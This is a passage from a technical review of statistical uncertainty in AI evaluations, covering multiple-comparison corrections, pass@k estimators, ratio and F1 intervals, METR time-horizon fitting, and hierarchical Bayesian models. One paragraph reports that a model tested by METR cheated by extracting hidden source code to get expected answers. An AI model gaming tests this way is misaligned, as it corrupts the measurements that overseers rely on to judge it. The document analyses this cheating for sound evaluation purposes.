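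The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, and reduced the false positive rate in this simulation to 4.2%. *Holm's method* gives the same protection but detects more real differences. It tests the smallest of *m* p-values against 5%/*m*, the next smallest against 5%/(*m* − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. To correct intervals instead of tests, the evaluator can use a larger multiplier. Bonferroni raises it from 1.96 to 2.94 for 15 comparisons and to 3.20 for 36, which makes each of the 36 intervals 63% wider.

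Another approach first tests whether the systems differ at all. A *repeated-measures analysis of variance* divides the variation in scores into a part due to the systems, a part due to the questions and a remainder. If the systems' part is large relative to the remainder, at least one system differs from the others. With two systems, this analysis is the same as the paired *t*-test. The *Friedman test* ranks the systems on each question instead of using their scores, so it is a useful check for yes/no results.

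Mandujano Reyes applied these methods to six small language models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro. The models scored between 23.8% and 29.1%. The repeated-measures analysis gave a p-value of 0.0005, compared with 0.013 for an analysis that ignored which question each answer belonged to. Of the 15 pairs of models, 5 differed significantly in uncorrected paired tests and 3 after either correction.

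He also fitted a mixed model. His first version had a random effect for each subject, such as law or physics, but none for each question. Its standard error for a difference was 1.57 points, about what an unpaired analysis would give. Adding a random effect for each question reduced this to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from the paired test. Software will fit the first version with no warning, so an evaluator can lose the benefit of pairing without noticing.

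Mandujano Reyes recommends testing all the systems together before comparing any pair. That is reasonable when the main question is whether the systems differ at all, but Holm's method controls false positives without the joint test. The number of comparisons matters more. An evaluator who planned to compare eight new systems with one existing system needs to correct for 8 comparisons, while someone who ranks all nine has implicitly made 36. As Chandrahas notes, the correction has to include every comparison the evaluator made, including unreported ones.

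### When only summary scores are available

Published reports often give each system's overall score but not its result on each question. Miller advises using the unpaired standard error, √(SE_A² + SE_B²), in this case. If the systems answered the same questions and their results are positively correlated, the interval will be too wide. A significant difference is therefore still credible, but a non-significant one might have been significant in a paired analysis, which requires the per-question results. Each system's standard error also has to account for any clusters, or the combined standard error may be too small.

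Chandrahas's reanalysis of nine models on MMLU used unpaired tests with Holm's correction, because he had only the overall scores and the number of questions, 14,042. Three of the eight neighbouring pairs did not differ significantly. Their gaps were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, each with a corrected p-value of 0.065, and all three would have been significant without the correction. Chandrahas acknowledges that three is an upper limit, since paired tests would probably be more sensitive. With paired tests, a correlation of only about 0.1 between the models' answers would probably have made all three gaps significant. The reanalysis is a good argument for publishing question-level results, but weak evidence that those three pairs are indistinguishable.

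Wang offers a less cautious rule of thumb. In his data, the paired standard error of the difference between two models was usually close to the standard error of a single model's score. For models with similar scores, this implies a correlation of about 0.5 between their per-question results. The rule applies to tests that grade answers as correct or incorrect, with one answer per question, and he has not checked it on attacks.

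A reader can also work out how high the correlation must be to support a claim. If a report gave only A's and B's scores and their clustered standard errors, a reader could calculate that the interval for the difference excludes zero only if the correlation is above about 0.73. The actual correlation is 0.91, but a reader couldn't know this without the request-level results.

With yes/no results, the totals alone may not show how strong the evidence of a difference is. Totals of 18 and 13 broken requests out of 100 are compatible with any discordant split from 5 to 0 up to 18 to 13. The mid-p value would be 0.03 for a 5 to 0 split and 0.38 for an 18 to 13 split.

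A report comparing two systems could solve the problem by adding one number, the standard error of the paired difference. Leaderboards are harder, because a single error bar per system generally can't be right for every comparison. Wang points out that two similar models may both differ greatly from a third, so the margin for comparing them with the third would be far too wide for comparing them with each other. Miller recommends publishing the differences, their standard errors and the correlations for each pair. Releasing every system's result on every question would let readers calculate these themselves. The comparison is still fair only if the systems were tested under the same conditions, which Chandrahas could not establish for the nine MMLU scores.

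## What interval suits a metric that is not a plain average?

The standard errors in the previous sections apply to averages, but evaluators also report other metrics, such as the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, the ratio of two rates, or a number read off a fitted curve. Some of these become averages once the evaluator calculates the right value for each item. For the rest, the evaluator has to work out how chance variation in the data affects the metric.

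### Success within *k* attempts

An attacker who can try again cares whether any attempt succeeds. Programming tests use the same measure under the name pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem passes every check. The obvious method is to make exactly *k* attempts per item and count the items with at least one success, but *PythonSaga* (2024), a programming benchmark, notes that this gives a high variance. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), by Chen and colleagues, instead makes *n* attempts, where *n* is at least *k*, counts the *c* successes and calculates

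chance of success within *k* attempts = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. If the item's true success rate is *p*, any choice of *k* attempts has probability (1 − *p*)^*k* of containing only failures. The share therefore equals (1 − *p*)^*k* on average, which makes the estimate unbiased.

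If a request succeeded in 2 of its 5 attempts, 3 of the 10 possible pairs of attempts contain only failures, so the estimated chance of at least one success in two attempts is 0.7. Each request gets one value like this and the score is their average, so the usual methods for independent, clustered or paired items still work. For success on *all* of *k* attempts, the value for a request with *c* successes in *n* attempts is C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*).

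| System A's success rate | Score | 95% interval for the wider pool |
|---|---|---|
| On one attempt | 12% | 6.2% to 17.8% |
| Within two attempts | 14.5% | 8.0% to 21.0% |
| Within five attempts | 18% | 11.7% to 26.7% |
| On all five attempts | 8% | 4.1% to 15.0% |

The first two intervals use the standard deviation of the request values. In the last two rows, each request has a single yes/no result, so the Wilson interval applies, with *n* = 100. Comparisons work the same way. System B's rate within two attempts is 9.9%, and the paired interval for the difference of 4.6 points runs from 1.5 to 7.7 points.

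Putting the average rate into 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, instead of averaging the item-level values, can give a result that is far too high. For system A and five attempts, it gives 47% instead of 18%. The formula would be right if every request had a 12% chance of success on every attempt, but eight requests succeeded every time and 82 never did, so extra attempts made no difference to them. The curve 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* rises steeply at first and then flattens, so its value at the average rate is always at least as high as the average of its values across requests. Converting the ends of the 12% score's interval in the same way gives a range of 27% to 62%, which excludes the observed 18%.

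Applying the formula to each request separately causes the opposite error. A request with one success in five has an observed rate of 20%, which the formula turns into a 67% chance of success within five attempts, even though one of its five attempts succeeded. Over all of system A's requests, the result is 16.4%. Chen and colleagues show that this method consistently underestimates the true value, because the observed rate is noisy and the formula's curve bends downwards.

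Reports also differ in how many attempts they use per problem. *PythonSaga* notes that the StarCoder evaluation made 200 attempts for open-source models and 20 for models available only through a provider's interface. Both give unbiased estimates of the same quantity, but those from 20 attempts are noisier.

The formula can't estimate success within more attempts than the evaluator made. Suppose system A's 82 unsuccessful requests each had a true success rate of 2%. About 90% of such requests would fail all five attempts, yet 64% would succeed at least once in 50. The data can't easily distinguish a 2% rate from zero, so any estimate for 50 attempts depends on assumptions about the requests that never succeeded.

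If the claim covers only these 100 requests, the evaluator needs to know how much each request's value would change if the system tried it again. For success within five attempts, the evaluator can't estimate this from five attempts per request, because they give only one result. Ten attempts would give two separate sets of five to compare.

### Ratios

The attack success rate for system B is two thirds of the rate for system A, so a developer might claim that B reduces successful attacks by a third. The *delta method* finds a standard error for this ratio, *R*, by approximating it as a linear function of the two rates near their estimates. If chance changes A's rate by a small amount *a* and B's rate by *b*, *R* changes by about (*b* − *Ra*) divided by A's rate.

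The evaluator therefore calculates B's average minus *R* times A's average for each request and treats these numbers as one sample. Their standard error, divided by A's rate of 0.12, is 0.088. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.49 to 0.84.

Building the interval for the logarithm of the ratio and then converting the limits back is usually better. The limits can't be negative, and the result doesn't depend on which system is in the numerator. For B over A, this gives 0.51 to 0.87, or a reduction of 13% to 49%. Ignoring that both systems received the same requests would widen the interval to 0.31 to 1.44, which includes 1, or no reduction.

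The straight-line approximation is poor when the rate in the denominator is small compared with its standard error. Resampling whole requests avoids the approximation but can also fail on such data. If only three of the 100 requests had ever succeeded on A, about 5% of the resamples would contain none of them, leaving the ratio undefined.

An *odds ratio* compares two systems' success-to-failure ratios. To calculate an interval for it, Bowyer and colleagues draw many values from each system's Beta posterior, compute the odds ratio for each pair of draws, and take the middle 95% of the results. This interval had excellent coverage in their simulations of two systems with independent results. Intervals based on Fisher's exact test, the standard alternative, were too wide in small samples.

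### F1 scores

Evaluators often use F1 to score classifiers, such as filters that flag harmful text. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that the classifier was right to flag, *recall* is the share of items it should have flagged that it did flag, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × true positives / ( 2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives )

Suppose the evaluator predicts that any request that broke system A at least once will also break system B. Of the 18 requests this rule flags, 12 broke B and 6 did not. The rule misses one request that broke B and correctly leaves out the other 81. Precision is 67%, recall is 92% and F1 is 24/31, or 0.77. The delta method gives an interval of 0.61 to 0.94 for F1.

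Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval instead. It uses the *Dirichlet distribution*, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. The uniform prior adds one to each of the four counts. The analyst then draws thousands of plausible sets of four proportions, calculates F1 for each set and takes the middle 95% of the F1 values. Here the interval is 0.56 to 0.88.

In their simulations with 3 to 100 items, the Bayesian interval's coverage stayed close to its intended level, while the bootstrap's was consistently too low. They also list the delta method among those with poor coverage in small samples. The main simulation again drew the true values from the Bayesian method's own prior, which matters for a test with few positives. F1 excludes the 81 true negatives, so it is calculated from only the other 19 requests. The prior adds one true positive and two errors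 to those 19, which lowers the estimate.

F1 also has a simple interval that needs no prior. F1 equals 2*J*/(1 + *J*), where *J* is the share of true positives among the 19 requests that the rule flagged or that broke B. If the requests are independent, the Wilson interval for 12 out of 19 runs from 41% to 81%, and converting its ends gives an F1 of 0.58 to 0.89. Bowyer and colleagues did not test this method, but it should have the Wilson interval's good coverage. A small test scored with F1 therefore does not necessarily need a Bayesian analysis.

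The Dirichlet and Wilson calculations both assume independent items. If the items come in clusters, the evaluator can resample whole clusters or use the delta method with a clustered standard error. Evaluators also commonly omit the interval. For example, Bowyer and colleagues note that the Llama 3 report gives none for metrics that aren't simple averages.

### Scores averaged over several tests

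Leaderboards often combine a system's scores on several tests into one number. If the tests have separate, independently drawn items, the standard error of the weighted average is

√( *w*₁² SE₁² + *w*₂² SE₂² + … )

where the weights *w* add up to 1. Suppose a system scores 50% on a test with 5,000 questions and 50% on a test with 100. With equal weights, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, nearly all of it from the small test. Pooling the 5,100 questions reduces it to 0.7 points, but the small test then makes up only 2% of the score. The pooled score is more precise because it measures something else.

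The choice of weights can matter more than sampling error. Suppose again that system A's requests come from five policy categories, with success rates of 30%, 12%, 10%, 5% and 3%. Equal weights give a rate of 12%. If the evaluator believes that 60% of real attacks fall in the first category and 10% in each of the others, the rate becomes 21%, which is above the upper limit of 17.8% for the equally weighted score. That limit accounts only for the variation from drawing new requests, and collecting more requests would not show which weights are right.

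*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* therefore combines interval methods with plots of different task weightings. It applies them to the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, a collection of image tasks, and finds that one model dominates certain types of task despite a poor overall result. An evaluator who has a reason for particular weights should choose them before seeing the scores. Without such a reason, showing how the ranking changes with the weights is more informative than attaching a narrow interval to one arbitrary average.

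### Fitting a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a widely cited metric that comes from a fitted curve. As *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines it, AI's *50% time horizon* is the time humans typically take on tasks that the AI completes with a 50% success rate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the version of the test that METR introduced in January 2026. It has 228 tasks in 79 families of related tasks, and each task has a human completion time. METR then fits a curve to each AI's results:

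log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time *t*. The chance is 50% when the right-hand side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*). The horizon's logarithm is a ratio of two estimates, and it is very uncertain when the slope *β* is small and poorly measured.

METR (2026) calculates the interval with a *hierarchical bootstrap*. The procedure draws families of tasks with replacement, then tasks within each family, then attempts within each task. For each resample, it recalculates the weights that reduce the influence of each task in a large family, refits the curve and records the horizon. The interval contains the middle 95% of the recorded horizons.

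Drawing families first is right if METR wants to generalize to new families of tasks. Drawing tasks and attempts as well probably makes the interval somewhat too wide, as resampling the runs did in Indeed's simulation. Drawing attempts probably adds little width, since an AI's attempts at a task usually have the same outcome. Nguyen and Fithian found that all the attempts agreed in 83% of cases, compared with the about 60% they would have expected if attempts were independent and success depended only on the AI and the task's length.

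In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance on every such task, six attempts at a task would all have the same result only about 3% of the time. As with system A's requests, we can't infer that two attempts at a task near the horizon give a 75% chance of at least one success.

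### Why the intervals became so wide

METR's intervals historically ran from about half to twice the estimate, according to its note on the method's limitations (METR, 2026). The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, the interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours.

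The upper limit of 55 hours exceeds the length of the longest tasks in the test, which take humans about 30 hours. Estimating the 50% point requires successes on shorter tasks and failures on longer ones. An AI that solves most of the hardest tasks provides few failures, so there is little evidence for an upper limit. Some bootstrap samples omit most of the few task families on which the AI failed, and the fitted curve then falls so slowly that it reaches 50% far beyond the longest task. More attempts at the same tasks would hardly help. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks.

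Even well inside the range, a handful of tasks can determine the result. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the original test, counts only 14 tasks of the lengths that mattered most at the time. It points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet had an estimated horizon of 59 minutes. The AI had failed every task lasting two to four hours, and those failures lowered the whole curve.

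METR notes that comparisons between AIs are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because the AIs' results are correlated. But its bootstrap treats each AI independently. To compare two AIs, an analyst should use the same resampled tasks for both, calculate the ratio of their horizons in each resample, and take the middle 95% of those ratios as the interval.

The direct remedy is to add longer tasks. METR did so in November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented its new capability evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take humans far longer than those in the original set. Longer tasks can provide the missing failures,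 but it is harder to measure how long they take humans, and the curve may have a different shape at those lengths.

### What the bootstrap leaves out

METR's bootstrap refits the same type of curve every time, so the interval doesn't include the error from using the wrong type of curve. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line in log₂ *t* with a flexible curve and found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AIs. Their curve predicted results on held-out families better than a straight-line version on all 12 measures. It substantially changed the estimated horizons of six AIs between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's published 95% intervals.

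The human times are also uncertain. METR usually has about four human attempts per task and averages the successful ones, but for 29% of the tasks it relies on an expert's estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an online reanalysis, included the uncertainty in these times and found that the intervals widened by 14%. A systematic error would matter much more. If all the human times were off by as much as individual people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The estimated time for horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, since an error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor doesn't affect their growth rate.

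The rule for scoring attempts can matter most. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard software setup. In one task, the AI extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's usual rule counts such attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because no data remained for several of the most informative long tasks.

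The highest of these estimates is at least 24 times the lowest, whereas the upper end of the interval under METR's usual rule is eight times the lower end. The three rules measure different things. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the AI solves tasks without cheating when it is free to cheat, which may understate what it could do if it didn't cheat. Counting it as success measures how often the AI gets a passing mark by any means. Discarding the attempts leaves a selected set of tasks that may be unusually easy or hard. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. When the scoring rule changes the estimate this much, evaluators should publish a separate estimate and interval for each reasonable rule, because a reader who saw only "5 to 40 hours" would not know that another rule gives more than 270 hours.

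## When is a hierarchical model better than a formula?

The methods so far each handle one feature of the data, such as groups of questions or two systems tested on the same items. A *mixed model* can handle several at once. The analyst models the probability of success with separate terms for the system, the item and any cluster, fits all the terms together, and calculates the score and its interval from the fit. This requires more assumptions than a formula does, and in a small test those assumptions can largely determine the result.

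### Building the model

Success rates have to stay between 0 and 1, so the model adds its effects on the *logit* scale, log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ), which has no limits. A logit of 0 is a success rate of 50%, −2 is about 12% and −5 is about 0.7%. The simplest useful model is

logit of the success rate = system effect + item effect

The system effect is one fixed number per system. The analyst treats the item effects as random draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation *σ* estimated from the data. An attack with a high item effect is more likely to succeed against every system. The model accounts for clustering by item because all attempts at an item share its effect, and for pairing because both systems share it too.

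If the items come from passages, the analyst adds a cluster effect, another normal draw that all questions on a passage share. When two systems, A and B, each make several attempts at every item, the model usually also needs a random effect for each combination of system and item. Without it, the model can't account for a request that works unusually well against A but not B, and it will tend to overstate the precision of the estimated difference between A and B for the wider pool of items.

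This is a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM). Adding priors on the system effects and the standard deviations makes it a hierarchical Bayesian model.

### The typical item and the average over items

A maximum-likelihood fit to system A's 500 attempts gives a system effect of about −9.6 and a *σ* of about 8. If the evaluator sets the item effect to zero and converts −9.6 back to a success rate, the result is about 0.007%, although A's observed score was 12%.

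The fit is fine, but 0.007% is the success rate of the median request. The rate for the wider pool is the average over all requests. To estimate it, the evaluator has to draw thousands of item effects from the fitted distribution, convert each one to a success rate and average the results, which gives 12.3%. The average is much higher because requests far above the median succeed nearly every time, and those below it can hardly lower the average when the median is already close to zero.

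*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of whether language models help novices with biology tasks, used a hierarchical model with random effects for each participant's skill. The analysts used the model to predict outcomes for every participant and task, then calculated the ratio of success rates from those predictions.

The approximate 95% interval for A from the fitted model is 7.4% to 19.1%. The Wilson interval with an effective sample size of 122 is 7.4% to 19.0%, so the model has no advantage over the formula for this score.

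### Partial pooling

The model is more useful when the evaluator wants a separate score for each of several small groups. Suppose again that A's requests come from five policy categories of 20 requests each, with success rates of 30%, 12%, 10%, 5% and 3%. A rate from 20 requests is noisy, and the highest of the five is probably high partly by luck. Reporting the 12% average for every category, though, would hide real differences.

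*Partial pooling* is a compromise that moves each group's estimate towards the overall average. In the simplest version, the weight on a group's own rate is

weight = between-group variance / ( between-group variance + sampling variance of the group's rate )

The five rates have a variance of 0.0115, of which about 0.0040 is sampling variance. The remaining 0.0075 is variance between categories, which gives each observed rate a weight of about 0.65. The estimate for the 30% category moves to about 24%, and the estimate for the 3% category moves to about 6%. More requests per category would reduce the sampling variance and keep the estimates closer to the observed rates.

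Pooling reduces the average error over many groups, but it can increase the error for a particular group. If A really does have a specific weakness in the 30% category, the pooled estimate of 24% understates the danger. A safety report should therefore print the unpooled rate next to the pooled one.

### The beta-binomial alternative

For grouped questions, Bowyer and colleagues use a hierarchical model that draws each group's success rate directly from a Beta distribution, without logits. The distribution has parameters *dθ* and *d*(1 − *θ*), where *θ* is the overall success rate and a larger *d* makes the groups more similar. The intraclass correlation is 1/(1 + *d*). The priors are uniform for *θ* and exponential with mean 1 for *d*.

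The mean of that Beta distribution is *θ*, so the population rate is already a parameter of the model and needs no averaging. The pooling is also easy to follow. For given *θ* and *d*, a group with *k* successes in *m* attempts has an estimated rate of (*k* + *dθ*)/(*m* + *d*), as if it had *d* extra attempts at the overall rate. For system A, *d* is about 0.3, and a request that failed all five attempts gets an estimate of 0.7%, while one that succeeded in all five gets 95%.

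The basic beta-binomial model covers one system and one level of grouping, so it is the simpler choice for a single system's score. A logit GLMM is simpler for most larger designs because it extends more easily to passages, templates and several systems that share items.

### The NIST analysis of 22 models

Keller and colleagues tested GLMMs on simulated data and on scores from 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). For generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, the simple-average method gave the widest intervals, averaging several trials per question gave narrower ones, and the GLMM gave the narrowest. All three methods gave similar estimated scores.

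NIST claims this extra precision only for models that are "well specified", and a narrower interval is no improvement if the model's assumptions are false. Fitting a model to System A alone, with five attempts per request, gave no extra precision. A model fitted to 22 systems has much more information about how difficulty varies across the questions.

The fit also separates the variance between questions from the variance within them. The tested models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one that asks whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, the models answered each question more consistently, but their performance varied more from question to question. Accuracy alone would not reveal this difference, which affects how to spend an evaluation budget. Extra attempts at the same questions would help more on the logic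 task, and new questions would help more on the table task.

The item effects estimate how difficult each question is. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, but the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimates. NIST suggests that people and language models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. Unlike a standard error, the estimates can also help identify individual questions that need checking.

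### HiBayES

In *HiBayES* (2025), Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues present a hierarchical Bayesian framework from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. They designed it partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, which they expect to become more common because running an AI agent on one task can cost hundreds of dollars. They compare the framework with conventional methods in three examples.

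In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. HiBayES estimated its success rate at 47% on coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on reasoning (83% to 85%). These are *highest posterior density intervals*, the narrowest ranges that contain 95% of the posterior probability. Multiplying the conventional standard errors by 1.96 gives practically the same intervals, 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%. Luettgau and colleagues describe the conventional error bars as much narrower and potentially misleading, but those bars show one standard error, while the Bayesian intervals cover 95%.

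They also criticize the conventional overall score, because pooling all the questions gives reasoning more than five times the weight of coding. This is fair, but averaging the two domain scores fixes it without a model. Their other objection is that a paired *t*-test would require padding or discarding data to make the two sets of questions equal in size. The two sets contain different questions, so the right test is an unpaired one, which allows unequal sizes.

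The second example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks. Unpaired *t*-tests and the hierarchical model both find differences on DS-1000, a coding test, and BoolQ, a reading test. The UK AI Security Institute's web summary, *HiBayES*, describes the differences as similar. The two language models answered the same questions, but neither analysis uses this pairing. The hierarchical model has effects for the language model, domain and subdomain but none for the question, so it loses the benefit of pairing, as did the first version of the mixed model in Mandujano Reyes.

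The third example is better suited to a hierarchical model. Four language models attempted the 165 tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, and two of them ran at several levels of reasoning effort. There were about 10 attempts per task in each condition and 11,650 in total. Like system A's requests, most tasks either always succeeded or always failed. A beta-binomial version of the hierarchical model scored better than a binomial version on WAIC, which estimates how well a model would predict new data. More reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty. It also helped o1 on easy and medium tasks, but with no clear gain on hard ones. A clustered formula could estimate each effect separately, but the hierarchical model estimates them together and shares information across tasks.

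To compare two systems, the analyst should use the fitted model to calculate the posterior distribution of the difference between them, then check whether it lies within a margin chosen in advance. This should replace the framework's current rule, by which Luettgau and colleagues conclude that two systems differ if their intervals don't overlap, and perform equally well if the narrower interval lies wholly inside the wider one. Suppose one model gets 5 of 10 questions right, with an interval of roughly 23% to 77%, and another gets 60% of 5,000, with an interval of 59% to 61%. Under that rule, the two models count as equally good, although the first model's true rate could easily be 30%.

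Luettgau and colleagues also write that their approach needs no correction for multiple comparisons because it estimates everything in one model. Partial pooling does reduce false positives by pulling the systems' estimates together, but the size of the reduction depends on the amount of pooling. With a very wide prior on the differences between systems, there is almost no pooling and so almost no protection against false positives.

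### How stable are the estimates when data are scarce?

None of the three HiBayES examples checks coverage against a known true value. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a later paper from a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examines small datasets more directly. It compares naive confidence intervals, a bootstrap of items, a cluster bootstrap and hierarchical Bayesian models on question-answering tests and an agent benchmark.

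Methods that ignored the grouping gave biased estimates, which could make models look significantly different when they are not. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the grouping, but its estimates changed substantially with the amount of data. The hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

Stability is desirable, but stable estimates can be inaccurate. Always answering 50%, for example, would give perfectly stable estimates. Hierarchical models are stable partly because pooling and priors limit how much the estimates vary when data are scarce, which helps only if the estimates stay near the truth. A simulation in which the groups differ more than is likely under the prior would be a more demanding test.

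### When the prior decides the answer

The priors in HiBayES show how much this can matter. Luettgau and colleagues call them "mildly informative", but in the first example the prior on the spread between domains puts 95% of its probability below 0.2 on the logit scale, or about 5 percentage points near a success rate of 50%. That example had thousands of questions, so the prior hardly mattered, and the fitted gap between coding and reasoning was 37 points.

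Now suppose each domain had only 20 questions, which is the kind of small test the framework is intended for. If the model got 9 right in one domain (45%) and 17 in the other (85%), the published prior would shrink the estimated gap from 40 points to about 2. With a prior ten times as wide, the estimated gap would be between 25 and 30 points. The estimate depends mostly on the prior because two domains provide only one difference from which to learn how much domains vary.

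The prior on overall performance also needs checking in attack tests. It is centred on 50% and gives only about a 2.5% chance that the average attack success rate is below 10%, where a well-defended system's rate should be. An evaluator who copied this prior would be assuming that such systems are rare.

Researchers disagree about what to do instead. Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors on success rates so that the benchmark results determine the interval, and warn that informative priors can introduce bias. Luettgau and colleagues reply that a uniform prior is often unreasonable, because evaluators usually know something from earlier models or similar tests, and that stating a prior explicitly lets others criticize it. Both positions make sense for a single success rate, but neither removes the difficulty of choosing a prior for the spread between a handful of groups. No prior is neutral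 there, so the evaluator should show the results for several.

### When the item effects have the wrong distribution

A mixed model usually assumes that item effects follow a normal curve, and the data may not be able to confirm this. Here are four models of system A, with the number of requests that each predicts in three groups:

| Model of the requests | Never succeeded | Mixed results | Always succeeded | Predicted success within 50 attempts |
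|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same 12% rate for every request | 53 | 47 | 0 | 99.8% |
| Normal item effects on the logit scale | 82 | 10 | 8 | 27% |
| Beta distribution of success rates | 83 | 10 | 7 | 24% |
| About 80% of requests can never succeed, Beta distribution for the rest | 82 | 10 | 8 | 20% |
| **Observed** | **82** | **10** | **8** | |

The first model clearly fails to match the data. The other three match it about equally well and would give similar intervals for the 12% score, but their predictions differ for an attacker who tries 50 times. The choice of distribution therefore matters most when the evaluator uses the model to extrapolate.

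Clusters can be uncertain in the same way. Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, group prompts by the similarity of their text before fitting a hierarchical Bayesian model. They report 4% to 73% lower average error on tests of resistance to attacks. Grouping by text could help when nobody recorded where the prompts came from, but similar wording doesn't prove that the test's builders sampled the prompts as a group.

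### Analyst freedom, and how to check the result

A paired standard error requires few choices from the evaluator. A hierarchical model also requires choosing the effects, their distributions, the priors and the software, and these choices can change borderline results. In the six-model comparison from Mandujano Reyes, corrected paired tests found three significant differences. Two of them remained significant in the full mixed model, but the third narrowly missed, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a threshold of 0.0033. Mandujano Reyes considers both procedures defensible.

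A hierarchical model is also harder to audit. Anyone with the item-level results can recompute a paired interval in a spreadsheet, but checking a hierarchical model also requires the code, the priors, and enough expertise to tell whether the software worked.

Analysts can address these concerns in several ways. For Bayesian models, they first check the computation by running several independent *chains*, sequences of random draws from the posterior, and confirming that the chains agree. Luettgau and colleagues use four chains. Agreement shows that the software has found the posterior of the stated model, but a badly chosen model can also pass this check.

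*Predictive checks* examine the model itself. Before seeing the data, the analyst simulates results from the priors and checks whether they look plausible. The HiBayES prior for domains would rarely produce a gap as large as the 37 points between coding and reasoning, which should prompt a wider prior. After fitting, the analyst simulates new datasets and compares them with the real one, as in the table for system A. The HiBayES paper recommends the first check but doesn't cover the second.

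Analysts can also choose a model by cross-validation, which estimates how well each candidate predicts observations left out of the fit. The biology trial used it to choose among four models of task success, with and without pooling across tasks and with and without participant effects. This is better than choosing the model with the most convenient result, especially if the analysts commit to the method beforehand. But a model that predicts individual outcomes well may still give the wrong interval for a population average, so analysts still need a *sensitivity analysis*, which repeats the calculation under other reasonable priors and distributions.

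Published code makes all of this easier to inspect. The UK AI Security Institute offers HiBayES as a public package with built-in models and recommended checks. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) used hierarchical Bayesian models to test whether stopping an evaluation early would have changed its conclusions, and it lists the number of chains, draws per chain, warm-up period and random seed. With these settings and the data, code and priors, another analyst could reproduce the fit and then try different assumptions.

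### When the model and the clustered formula agree

Mandujano Reyes works out that a linear mixed model and the clustered standard error should agree on average if the covariances between questions are the same in every cluster. The model assumes that any two questions in the same cluster have the same covariance, which is the variance of the cluster effects. The clustered formula estimates the covariances from the observed scores and allows them to differ between clusters.

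The formula and the hierarchical model can disagree when some passages have nearly identical questions and others have varied ones. Given enough clusters, the formula still estimates the right variance, while the model fits one compromise correlation to all the passages. Unequal cluster sizes may also make the scores themselves differ, because the model gives each question in a large cluster less weight. If the reading test has one passage of 20 questions and five passages of 4, and the intraclass correlation is 0.5, the large passage counts for half of the plain average but only about 19% of the model's estimate. The evaluator has to decide which weights fit the claim.

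The software can also fail without an obvious warning. In an early version of his simulation, Mandujano Reyes fitted a mixed model to weakly clustered right-or-wrong data. The software estimated both variance components as zero, so the fitted model made no adjustment for the clusters he had built into the data. A linear model is only an approximation for right-or-wrong scores, and he recommends checking it against a logistic model or a rank-based test.

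The formula is the better default for one system's average or a paired difference when there are at least a few dozen clusters, because it makes fewer assumptions and a hierarchical model usually gives nearly the same answer. The hierarchical model is worth the extra work when the evaluator wants scores for many small groups, is comparing several systems on shared items with more than one level of grouping, or needs to know which items are hard. Neither method is reliable by itself with fewer than about ten clusters, so the evaluator should publish the model's interval under several priors or collect more clusters.

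## How should uncertainty in an attack success rate be reported?

System A's attack success rate is 12%, 18% or 8%, depending on whether the evaluator counts individual attempts that succeeded, requests that succeeded at least once in five attempts, or requests that succeeded in all five. Each rate needs its own interval, so a report has to state which rate it estimates.

### Three quantities with one name

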